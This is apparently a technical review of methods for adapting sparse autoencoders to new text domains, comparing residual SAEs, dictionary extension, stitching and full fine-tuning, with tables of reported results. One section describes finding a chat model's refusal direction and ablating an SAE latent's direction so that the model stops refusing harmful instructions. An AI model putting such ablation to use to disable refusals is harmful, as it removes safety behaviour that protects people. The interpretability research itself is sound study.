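The residual encoder reads the original activation $x$, even though it is trained to help predict $e$. The two SAEs can therefore run at the same time, and together they are equivalent to one wider SAE, with the new encoder rows stacked under the old ones and the new decoder vectors placed beside the old ones. If the residual encoder read $e$, it could run only after the first SAE had finished.

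The residual decoder has no bias, so it changes the reconstruction only when one of its latents is active. A bias $b$ would change every reconstruction, including those of source-domain text. Training the first SAE's own decoder bias brings its average error on source text close to zero, so the extra bias would raise the squared error there by about $\|b\|^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e - b\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|e\|^2 - 2\,b\cdot\mathbb{E}[e] + \|b\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\,\|e\|^2 + \|b\|^2$$

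### Results in three domains

Koriagin and colleagues tested SAE Boost on Qwen-2.5-7B, using an SAE they had trained themselves, and on Llama-3.1-8B, using a published one. For each domain, they trained a residual SAE on 1 billion tokens. The table shows scores without and with the residual SAE. Cross-entropy can be compared only within a row.

| Text | Explained variance, Qwen | Explained variance, Llama | Cross-entropy, Qwen | Cross-entropy, Llama |
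|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.551 → 0.702 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 1.208 → 0.995 |
| Russian | 0.455 → 0.725 | 0.657 → 0.713 | 4.716 → 2.060 | 2.538 → 2.411 |
| UN debates | 0.693 → 0.774 | 0.668 → 0.756 | 2.464 → 2.279 | 2.350 → 2.240 |

The residual SAE helped more where the Qwen SAE did worse. Across seven languages, the Qwen SAE alone explained between 35% (Japanese) and 57% (Dutch) of the variance. Adding a residual SAE for each language raised this to between 70% and 75%, about the same as the 72% on the educational web pages the Qwen SAE was trained on.

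Adding any one of the three residual SAEs barely changed explained variance on those web pages. It was between 0.717 and 0.719 for Qwen, compared with 0.719 before, and between 0.671 and 0.676 for Llama, compared with 0.672 before. The number of active latents rose by at most one, so the residual SAEs were almost inactive on general text.

Residual SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and the interference became negligible only after about 200 million tokens. Someone with a small target dataset could instead raise the new latents' thresholds until they rarely activate on general text, or turn on the residual SAE only for target-domain inputs. Koriagin and colleagues tested neither option. They count needing no general text as an advantage of their method, but checking for this damage requires at least some.

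### Comparison with other ways of adapting the SAE

Koriagin and colleagues compared SAE Boost with three alternatives on the Qwen SAE, giving each the same 1 billion tokens. Dictionary extension adds 1,024 latents to the original SAE and trains only those, starting either from random values or from copies of the latents most active on the target text. Their form of stitching fine-tunes a copy of the whole SAE, finds the 1,024 latents that changed most and puts them into the original. Full fine-tuning retrains everything on target text. These are the results for UN debates:

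| Method | UN explained variance | UN L0 | General explained variance | General L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.693 | 56 | 0.719 | 50 |
| SAE Boost | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Extension, random start | 0.774 | 64 | 0.716 | 52 |
| Extension, copied latents | 0.770 | 64 | 0.714 | 52 |
| Stitching | 0.703 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 | 50 | 0.515 | 81 |

SAE Boost and dictionary extension minimise the same error if the extended SAE's old latents are frozen and its new ones have their own activation rule. In both cases, the error is $x - \hat{x}$ minus the new latents' output. Any difference between the methods must then come from details such as the starting values or whether old and new latents compete for the same limited number of active places. Koriagin and colleagues attribute the extended SAE's slightly lower scores on general text to this competition.

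The difference is small in any case. When Koriagin and colleagues let the residual SAE use 10 latents per token instead of 5, it explained 0.781 of the variance at an L0 of 66. By interpolation, SAE Boost would score about 0.778 at the extended SAE's L0 of 64, where the extended SAE scored 0.774. In the other two domains, the extended SAE explained more of the variance but used more latents:

| Method | Chemistry explained variance | Chemistry L0 | Russian explained variance | Russian L0 |
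|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Boost | 0.716 | 52 | 0.725 | 62 |
| Extension | 0.726 | 56 | 0.741 | 71 |
| Stitching | 0.590 | 49 | 0.505 | 60 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.837 | 50 | 0.829 | 50 |

The evidence therefore supports adding latents to a frozen SAE, but it gives little reason to prefer a separate residual SAE over an extended dictionary.

Full fine-tuning is a stronger alternative to SAE Boost, explaining far more of the variance in every domain with fewer active latents. Using more residual latents does not eliminate the difference. On UN debates, a residual SAE with 50 active latents per token reached only 0.798, at an L0 of 106, while the fine-tuned SAE reached 0.850 at an L0 of 50. This is probably because fine-tuning can adapt all the latents to the new domain, while SAE Boost still uses most of its active latents for an encoding designed for web pages.

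Full fine-tuning causes forgetting. On general text, explained variance fell from 0.719 to 0.515 after training on UN debates and to 0.448 after training on chemistry, even though more latents were active than before. This is a harsh version of fine-tuning because it uses no replay. Koriagin and colleagues also varied the number of training steps and mixed in other data, and report that SAE Boost still offered a better compromise between the two domains, though this doesn't matter to someone who only needs the target domain.

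### Stitching and novel latents

Stitching began as a way to find out what a larger SAE learns that a smaller one misses. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) compared two SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder vector in the smaller one. They called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was 0.7 or less, and a reconstruction latent if it was higher. A reconstruction latent repeats or refines something the smaller SAE already has.

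One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the squared reconstruction error rises by 0.589 in the smaller SAE and by 0.293 in the larger one.

To test the distinction, they added each latent to the smaller SAE on its own. This reduced the squared error for 628 of the 657 novel latents but increased it for 598 of the 879 reconstruction latents. The error formula used earlier for setting thresholds shows why. A new latent reduces the error only if what the other latents leave unexplained has a component along its vector larger than half the latent's strength. If an old latent already covers the concept, almost nothing is left along that vector, and the SAE counts the concept twice. A reconstruction latent should therefore replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

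The threshold of 0.7 is not a general rule. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses it for GPT-2 but uses 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs. Even in the GPT-2 test, 281 latents above the threshold reduced the error.

Unlike the original method, the stitching that Koriagin and colleagues tested selects latents that changed a lot during fine-tuning. Such a latent is not necessarily novel, since it may have moved towards another latent's old direction. It also learned to work alongside other fine-tuned latents that stitching leaves out. The score of 0.703 on UN debates, hardly better than no adaptation, is therefore weak evidence of how well the original method would do. A better test would train an SAE on the target domain and add only the latents with no close match in the old dictionary.

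### Combining several domains

Because each residual SAE is separate, people could in principle train one for each domain and add together whichever they need. Koriagin and colleagues tried this with all three of theirs at once:

| Text | One residual SAE: explained variance | L0 | All three: explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.716 | 52 | 0.711 | 54 |
| Russian | 0.725 | 62 | 0.714 | 66 |
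| UN debates | 0.774 | 61 | 0.770 | 62 |

The combination lost little explained variance on general text, scoring between 0.712 and 0.715 in different tables, compared with 0.719 originally. Its L0 was 52. Combining three extended dictionaries gave similar explained variance but a higher L0, which reached 81 on Russian text. Combining three sets of stitched latents, however, lowered explained variance on chemistry and UN debates below the score with no adaptation.

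On Russian text, the chemistry and UN residual SAEs together activated four more latents per token and made the reconstruction worse. They interfere because each was trained to correct the frozen SAE's error without the other residual SAEs present. In the three-axis example, two residual SAEs that had both learned the third axis would reconstruct (1, 0, 1) as (1, 0, 2), an error as large as with neither of them.

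Chemistry, Russian and UN debates have little in common, so this was an easy test. Overlapping domains, such as several related kinds of harmful content, would be more likely to activate one another's latents. If each of ten residual SAEs added 5 latents on the same token, they would raise an L0 of 50 to 100. When Bussmann and Leask combined novel latents from SAEs of many sizes into one SAE with 10,485 latents, its L0 was 109.7, compared with 44.1 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. They also had to retrain the decoder, because latents from different SAEs shared some directions and together overestimated them.

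Training the residual SAEs one after another avoids much of the double counting. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) trained up to eight SAEs, each on the error left by all the earlier ones. On Gemma-2-2B, eight SAEs together explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 94.8% for a single SAE with the same total number of latents and similar sparsity. However, the SAEs are no longer interchangeable and have to run in order, because each encoder reads the error left by the earlier SAEs rather than the original activation.

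Gadgil and colleagues trained and tested residual SAEs on the same general text and found that they improved reconstruction even without a new domain. Some of SAE Boost's gain, especially on UN debates, might therefore come from having more latents of any kind. Training a residual SAE on more web pages and testing it on UN debates would measure this, but Koriagin and colleagues report no such control.

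### What the reconstruction error contains

SAE Boost assumes that the frozen SAE's error consists mainly of concepts it has no latents for. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far this is true of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on general text. They used linear regression to predict each SAE's error from the original activation. If the dictionary lacks a direction, the error along it is the activation's component in that direction, so linear regression can predict it.

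The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The rest, called nonlinear error, seems to be different in kind. In the middle layers studied most closely, it stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at the same L0, so the extra latents were not reducing it. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part of the error reconstructed its target less accurately and had less interpretable latents than one trained on the linear part. The nonlinear part still contributed to the rise in cross-entropy in proportion to its size, so it cannot be ignored.

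A residual SAE trained on the whole error may therefore use some of its latents to model nonlinear error. Running the same regression on target-domain text would be a low-compute check before training one. If the linear part of the error is much larger there than on source text, the dictionary probably lacks directions that new latents could supply. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports a related result: on clinical text, general-purpose SAEs left more linearly predictable error than SAEs trained on that text.

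The error can also contain directions that the dictionary already has. If the right old latent exists but its pre-activation falls just below its threshold, its whole contribution ends up in the error, and the residual SAE may learn a duplicate. The duplicate improves reconstruction, but lowering the old latent's threshold would have done the same, as the drift view would predict. To distinguish missing directions from existing latents that failed to fire, one could first search for the best code with the old dictionary, then train the residual SAE only on the remaining error.

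### Duplicates and composites

Duplicates matter most when removing a concept, because setting one latent to zero leaves its copies active. Gadgil and colleagues saw signs of this when they tried to remove gender information from a classifier of people's professions by setting 20 latents to zero. A score of 1 would match a classifier trained on balanced data. For telling professors from nurses, a single large SAE scored 0.047, eight SAEs trained one after another scored 0.066, and eight trained independently from different random starts scored 0.021. They suggest that the independent SAEs contained more than 20 similar latents for gender, so some stayed active. But all three scores are very low, and the difference between the sequential SAEs and the single large one is within the margin of error.

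Koriagin and colleagues argue that SAE Boost mostly avoids duplicating the original latents. Its latents for UN debates were less similar to the original decoder vectors than the latents from extension or stitching were. They also looked up the nearest original latents for five of the chemistry latents. For a latent that responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, the nearest original latents responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

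A new vector with low similarity to every old vector is not a duplicate, but it may still be a combination of old ones. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE might have separate latents for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a latent for "blue square" because activating one latent is sparser than activating two. If a new vector combines $m$ orthogonal old vectors in equal amounts, its cosine similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.71 for two vectors and 0.5 for four. Under the 0.7 threshold, such a combination of three or more would count as novel.

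Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, used about four of them for each vector, and explained 55% of the variance. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. The latents of a residual SAE could be composites too, especially because a limit of five latents per token favours those that cover several things. To find out how many are, one could try to build each new vector from a few old ones, much as Galichin and colleagues did for the refusal direction.

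### Whether people can interpret the new latents

The new latents can lower error without matching concepts a person can name. Koriagin and colleagues tested for such matches with two automatic scores. In both, a language model receives a description of what activates a latent. For the detection score, it picks out the passages on which the latent is active, and for the fuzzing score, it judges whether the words highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

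| Latents | Text | Mean detection score | Mean fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 from the original SAE | Educational web pages | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 1,024 from the chemistry residual SAE | Chemistry | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The new latents did somewhat better, but the two groups were scored on different text. Chemical terms may be easier to recognise than whatever a random latent responds to in web text. A fairer comparison would score the original latents that are active on chemistry text. Gadgil and colleagues provide some support from a test without this problem. On Gemma-2-2B, eight SAEs trained one after another scored 0.814 for interpretability, and a single SAE of the same total size scored 0.805.

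New latents may also be narrower than users want. In a test on Pythia-160M, Gadgil and colleagues found that the first SAE had a latent for programming terms in general, while the last had one for specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". When they used a single latent to identify a document's language, accuracy was 0.920 for a similar set of SAEs and 0.942 for one large SAE. Using the best two latents raised the set's accuracy to 0.963. The chemistry latents that Koriagin and colleagues list are similarly specific, with separate ones for hydrogen and oxygen. To detect or suppress a broad subject, a user would probably need to find and combine many such latents.

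## The view that a new domain needs the whole autoencoder retrained

A residual SAE leaves the original latents unchanged, so it keeps an encoding learned from other data. People who favour retraining everything object to this because a concept that was rare in the old data may have no latent. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, a dictionary with 32,768 live latents has an even chance of having one for a concept that occurs about once in 33,000 tokens. Suppose a concept occurs once in a million tokens of web text but once in a thousand tokens of chat. An SAE trained on web text would need about 30 times as many latents for an even chance of including it, while an SAE trained on chat would probably include it at the original size.

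The web-text SAE may still reconstruct the concept through a combination of other latents, and none of the partial methods is sure to replace that combination with a single latent. A latent needs both a detector in the encoder and a vector in the decoder, and retraining only one of those parts cannot add both. A residual SAE can add both, but it learns only what the old latents fail to reconstruct. If they already reconstruct 80% of the concept, the new latent represents the remaining 20%, and setting it to zero removes only that 20%.

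### The refusal direction

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested how much an SAE's training text matters for the refusal direction. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One used the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chat models. The researchers put both datasets in the chat template so that they differed in content but not formatting.

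| SAE's training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 0.81 | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 0.75 | 0.502 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.81 | 0.280 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 0.74 | 0.616 |

On these measures the Pile SAE does only moderately worse on chat, but it does much worse at representing refusal. The researchers found the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They ranked each SAE's latents by how much their activations differed between the two sets, then used linear regression to fit the direction with the decoder vectors of the top $k$ latents. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to fit the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

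The chat SAE's top latent activated on template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The Pile SAE's top latents were harder to connect with refusal. One activated mainly at the end of the assistant's responses, and another on line breaks, often in chemistry text. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent harm in general, activating on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so a latent for such instructions would not have been worth learning.

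They then removed the direction of one latent at a time from the model and gave it 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the true refusal direction, and more effectively than removing the Pile latent's direction. The answers were often poor, but they were also often poor after removing the true refusal direction, because the model is so small.

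The researchers also trained SAEs on the base version of the model. A base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. This agrees with Galichin and colleagues' finding that new text causes more of the loss than fine-tuning the model does. It also helps explain why 64 latents from the web-text SAE reached a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction. The base model may already have had a suitable direction that web text seldom used.

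Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model, used only ReLU SAEs and trained a single SAE on each dataset. They trained every SAE from scratch and left fine-tuning an existing one to future work. Their results therefore show that the training text matters, but not that benefiting from better text requires discarding the old encoder or decoder.

Training on very narrow text may cause its own problems. In the discussion under the post, a reader asked what would happen if the training data consisted only of refusals. The reply was a guess that the SAE might split concepts inconveniently, using its spare latents for niche combinations of the few concepts it had to learn. A smaller SAE might avoid this.

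### SAEs trained only on medical text

*Resurrecting the Salmon* makes the broadest case for retraining the whole autoencoder. Its researchers collected about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or 50 million tokens, and trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models. Across the sparsity levels tested, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size, which Google DeepMind had trained on general text. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while the Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison included ones for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

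The medical SAEs had one advantage in the test that has little to do with medicine. The researchers put all the questions into a uniform format so that the SAEs would need fewer latents for text structure, and the Gemma Scope SAEs had not trained on that format. The paper compares its SAEs only with the unmodified Gemma Scope SAEs. Fine-tuning one of those on the same 50 million tokens would show how much starting from scratch contributed.

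Training on the domain also did not reduce every kind of error. The medical SAEs left less linearly predictable error than Gemma Scope, but the paper reports that their nonlinear error was higher, on a measure that covers all the variance in the activations. Total error fell because the linear error shrank by more than the nonlinear error grew.

### Fine-tuning compared with starting again

A 2024 experiment on Gemma 2B compared three ways to adapt an SAE to textbooks on a single subject, such as high-school biology or college mathematics, with 1 million to 10 million tokens per subject. The experimenter fine-tuned a whole general SAE, trained a small new SAE directly on the textbooks, and trained a residual SAE of the same small size. The general SAE had 16 latents per activation dimension, and the small SAEs had two.

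The fine-tuned and directly trained SAEs recovered slightly more of the model's performance than the general and residual SAEs together. But the residual SAE's latents activated less often on web text and were less similar to the old ones. In a blind test, two raters scored how specific latents from the directly trained and residual SAEs were to the subject, and the residual SAE's latents tended to score higher in both mathematics and biology. The raters marked 22 of 200 residual latents as particularly good, compared with 7 from the directly trained SAE.

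The fine-tuned SAE was not rated because the text that most strongly activated its latents was the same as before fine-tuning. Its latents were also active on web text about as often as the original ones. Fine-tuning had reduced the error without producing recognisably new latents, which counts somewhat against the retraining view. If the old SAE lacks a latent for a concept, fine-tuning may not create one, even when every weight can change. The experiment covered one model and a few subjects, so longer training or different settings might have changed the latents more.

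### Which weights move during full fine-tuning

In the textbook experiment, the encoder rows hardly changed, while the decoder vectors changed somewhat more. Gradient training can produce this pattern even when the encoder is inadequate for the new domain, so the pattern doesn't establish that the encoder was already right.

Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. For an active ReLU latent, leaving out the sparsity penalty, the gradient for its encoder row is

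$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(d_i\cdot r)\,x$$

The encoder gradient for a latent depends only on the part of the reconstruction error that lies along the latent's current decoder vector, whereas the decoder gradient includes error in every direction. A concept missing from the dictionary causes error in other directions, so training initially changes the decoder and barely changes the encoder.

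In the three-axis example, the first latent has the encoder row (1, 0, 0) and the decoder vector (1, 0, 0), and the target input is (1, 0, 1). The error is (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to the decoder vector, so the first encoder gradient is exactly zero. If training continues in very small steps on this input until the error disappears, the weights end up as follows:

| | Before | After | Cosine similarity |
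|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder row | (1, 0, 0) | (1.12, 0, 0.12) | 0.99 |
| Decoder vector | (1, 0, 0) | (0.80, 0, 0.80) | 0.71 |

The encoder row hardly changes direction, even though training could change it. The SAE still has no separate latent for the third axis, and the error on the source input (1, 0, 0) rises from 0 to 0.82, only slightly better than the error of 1 from decoder-only fine-tuning.

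The small encoder changes in the textbook experiment suggest that full fine-tuning on a little data can behave much like decoder-only fine-tuning, but they do not show that the encoder suits the new domain. Testing that would require fine-tuning the encoder alone, the decoder alone and the whole SAE on the same text, then comparing the three resulting SAEs at the same L0.

The pattern also varies between SAEs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, measured how far the weights rotated during a short fine-tune on the kind of text the SAEs had already seen. The decoder rotated more than the encoder in two TopK SAEs and in a ReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents, but less in a ReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents. Since there was no new domain, we cannot tell from these differences which part transfers.

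### Finding text about rare concepts

Retraining on a rare concept requires text about it, which may be scarce. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start with a small seed sample, search a general corpus for similar text, and fine-tune the whole SAE on the results. They call the resulting model a specialised SAE, a name others have used for a residual SAE.

For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, the corpus on which their Gemma 2B SAE had originally trained. They tried three ways of choosing the text:

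- BM25 looks for documents that share words with the seed, giving more weight to rare words.
- Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each document into a vector and picks those closest to the seed, so a document can match without using the same words.
- TracIn starts with the results of either search and ranks them by their influence on the SAE. For a candidate $a$ and the seed $s$, the score is $\nabla\mathcal{L}(a)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(s)$. A high score means that a small training step on the candidate would also reduce the loss on the seed.

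The SAEs fine-tuned on text from dense retrieval did better than those fine-tuned on text from BM25, and TracIn improved results slightly further. All of them beat an SAE fine-tuned on OpenWebText as a whole, a baseline that separates the benefit of relevant text from that of further training. The ranking was similar for toxic language, where a seed of 4,072 tokens yielded 5.25 million tokens of training text.

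Muhamed and colleagues also tested the physics SAEs on instructions and answers about physics, which look different from papers. BM25 did much worse on these. Training repeatedly on the seed helped with papers but hurt on instructions, probably because the SAE had overfitted to the seed's format. *Resurrecting the Salmon* used medical text with a uniform format, so it would be useful to test its SAEs on medical text in another format.

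To check whether the new SAE covered rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each decoder vector favoured most. The lists included more of the rare physics tokens after fine-tuning on retrieved text than after fine-tuning on general text. But they show which tokens each latent favours when active, not what activates it. Fine-tuning the decoder alone could therefore increase the number of rare tokens in the lists without making any latent better at detecting them.

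### Giving more weight to large errors

Even within physics text, ordinary training favours common concepts because it minimises the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to examples with large errors. For $N$ examples with losses $L_1$ to $L_N$, it is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. The ordinary average is 1.2, and each example has 10% of the weight in the gradient. At $t = 1$, the tilted loss is 1.49 and the badly reconstructed example has 45% of the weight. At $t = 5$, that example has more than 99.9% of the weight.

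The experiments used much larger values, 500 and a billion. Tilted training increased coverage of rare tokens, and descriptions of the resulting latents better predicted when they activated. Without the tilt, the specialised SAEs were no more interpretable than the baseline, although they reconstructed better. Tilting made reconstruction slightly worse at moderate sparsity, with an L0 of about 85 to 100 for physics, and much worse outside that range. Muhamed and colleagues warn that tilted training can be slow and numerically unstable.

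A large error can come from a rare concept, but it can also come from an activation with an extreme norm, like those that distorted the early transfer tests on Mistral-7B. Unless these activations are removed first, a strongly tilted loss could give them most of the weight in training.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tested their ordinary specialised SAEs on a practical task. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then tried to remove the latents that carried gender information. They specialised the SAEs on 8 million tokens retrieved using five biographies as the seed. The table gives percentage accuracy on a balanced test set, where the worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

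| Method | All groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| Latents removed, general SAEs | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Latents removed, specialised SAEs | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Latents removed and classifier retrained, general SAEs | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Latents removed and classifier retrained, specialised SAEs | 93.4 | 89.5 |

Specialisation raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but by only half a point once the classifier had been retrained. Retraining used the same biased biographies, so it required no extra data. This test also lacked the physics test's comparison with SAEs fine-tuned on 8 million tokens of random text.

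The benefit was larger when the original SAEs had obvious gaps. Muhamed and colleagues kept only 4,096 of the 32,768 latents in each SAE, which lowered worst-group accuracy to 48.6%. Fine-tuning the reduced SAEs raised it to 78.8%. With classifier retraining, fine-tuning raised it from 57.1% to 88.5%. Fine-tuning a whole SAE can therefore recover much of what missing latents provided, at least when they were removed deliberately.

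### Cheaper ways to train a whole SAE

Someone who needs SAEs for several layers of a model can avoid training each from scratch. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) started SAEs from the weights of the SAE for a neighbouring layer of Pythia-160M. The neighbour's SAE worked only partly without further training, but after fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, the SAEs roughly matched or outperformed those trained from scratch on 1 billion. Training half the SAEs from scratch and the other half on a tenth of the tokens reduces the total number of training tokens by 45%. They report savings of 42% when starting from the layer before and 46% when starting from the layer after.

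Many latents also kept their meaning and their position in the list, especially the most interpretable ones. Existing labels could therefore be a starting point for labeling the new SAE, though someone would need to check them. The latents diverged more in deeper layers, and the researchers advise caution around the last layer. The experiments suggest a way to save work after training one layer's SAE on a new domain. They all used the same text, though, so they do not test whether an old SAE is a good starting point for that domain.

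Karvonen saves training in a different way, by changing the loss for only the last part of the run. Ordinary training minimises the squared error in the activations, but some errors affect the model's predictions much more than others. One can train on the predictions directly, which gives better results for the same amount of data but requires running the language model, and working backwards through it, at every step. Karvonen does this for just the final 25 million tokens, using the loss

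$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\text{KL}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The weight $\alpha$ is recalculated for each batch and treated as a constant when computing gradients. This weighting makes the two terms equal in size and keeps their total at the scale of the original squared error, so the old sparsity penalty needs little adjustment.

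The short fine-tune reduced the rise in cross-entropy by 20–50%. In most settings on Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat training on predictions from the start, in about half the time. It did worse when only 20 latents could be active per token. A very small change to the SAE's weights produced more than half the benefit. Karvonen concludes that ordinary training leaves a simple error that several methods can correct.

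These experiments involved no change of domain either, so a short fine-tune on source text with the same loss might produce some of the cross-entropy reduction attributed to adaptation. Studies that report such a reduction could include that fine-tune as a control. Better predictions also did not always make the latents more useful. On SAEBench, a set of practical tests for SAEs, the fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved at finding concepts with single latents but got worse at removing misleading cues from a classifier. The TopK SAEs improved at removing such cues but got worse at unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents removes knowledge. Anyone adapting an SAE to suppress harmful content would need to test suppression directly.

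### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, reverse the usual procedure. They freeze the SAE and fine-tune the language model so that it works better with the SAE's reconstructions. To keep the change small, they use low-rank adaptation, which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and aims to match the original model's predictions.

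Adapting the model to the SAE with 15 million tokens of training reduced the rise in cross-entropy by 30–55% for Gemma Scope SAEs on models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adapting only the layer just after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting every later layer. The automatic interpretability score barely changed, at 0.830 compared with 0.832. In Karvonen's tests, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting the whole model, and combining it with other corrections added little.

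Chen and colleagues did not test a new domain, where the method could provide only limited help. Layers after the SAE receive the reconstruction, not the original activation. If two inputs give the same code at a token, adapting those layers cannot recover how their activations differed at that token. The model might compensate using other tokens, but the SAE would still lack a latent for the missing concept.

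One can also adapt layers before a TopK SAE. The model could then learn to represent the missing concept using directions the SAE already has. This might improve predictions, but it could also make existing labels wrong, because old latents would start to activate for the new concept.

A more basic objection is that people usually use an SAE to understand a particular model, and this method changes that model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that someone already running the model with an SAE inserted gets behaviour closer to the original. The adapted models also did about as well as the originals on general benchmarks, even without the SAE, though the 9-billion-parameter Gemma fell from 70.0% to 68.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But even a small change may be unacceptable to someone auditing a deployed model.

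### Cost, forgetting and labels

Retraining a whole SAE need not take more data than a partial method. The textbook experiment used at most 10 million tokens per subject, and the medical SAEs used about 50 million. The chat model's SAE needed 400 million, although a version trained on only 100 million tokens of instructions reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE. By comparison, Koriagin and colleagues trained each residual SAE on 1 billion tokens. The decoder refit from Lim and colleagues needs far less data than any of these, about 2,000 activations.

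A small training set may be enough for good reconstruction but not for stable latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the amount of training data and found that an SAE can perform well with much less than researchers commonly use. But separate training runs produced the same latents more reliably when they used more data. Someone who trains a small SAE from scratch on a new domain should therefore expect a repeat run to produce a partly different set of latents, which would need its own labels.

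Those who prefer to add latents object to full retraining mainly because it can cause forgetting. Full fine-tuning without replay made the Qwen SAE much worse on general text. Keeping the old SAE for general text and using the new one only for target text avoids this problem. Another option is to mix domain text into the general training data. Kissane and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding synthetic text about bioweapons led an SAE to learn more latents on the subject. They had hoped that one SAE could serve every purpose, but now consider this much less likely. They suggest that very wide SAEs trained on diverse data might still do so, but recommend trying a domain-specific SAE when an existing one fails at a safety task.

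Labels are harder to preserve. An SAE trained from scratch has none, and its latents have no fixed correspondence with the old ones. Fine-tuning kept the labels usable in the textbook experiment because the latents still responded to nearly the same things. But a fine-tune that adds new concepts has to reassign existing latents to them, and unless those latents were dead or redundant, some of the old labels will become wrong.

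## Whether good reconstruction shows that concepts have carried over

Explained variance can be high even if no single latent matches a concept in the new domain, because the SAE can reconstruct the concept by combining the directions of several existing latents. For example, the latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together reconstruct New York City.

If a latent represents the same concept in both domains, it should activate on examples of that concept in both, and changing it should affect the model's output in the same way. Several researchers have tested the first condition by training probes on a frozen SAE's latents in one domain and testing them in another. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Sparse probes use one or a few latents, while dense probes use the whole activation and need no SAE.

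### Recognising unanswerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that show whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They used published SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, made for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, and five datasets:

- SQuAD pairs a short passage with a question that the passage may or may not answer.
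- IDK contains more questions in the same style.
- BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- Equations asks for the value of an expression, which sometimes includes an undefined variable.
- Celebrities asks the age of a named person, who is either a well-known actor or someone with a randomly generated name.

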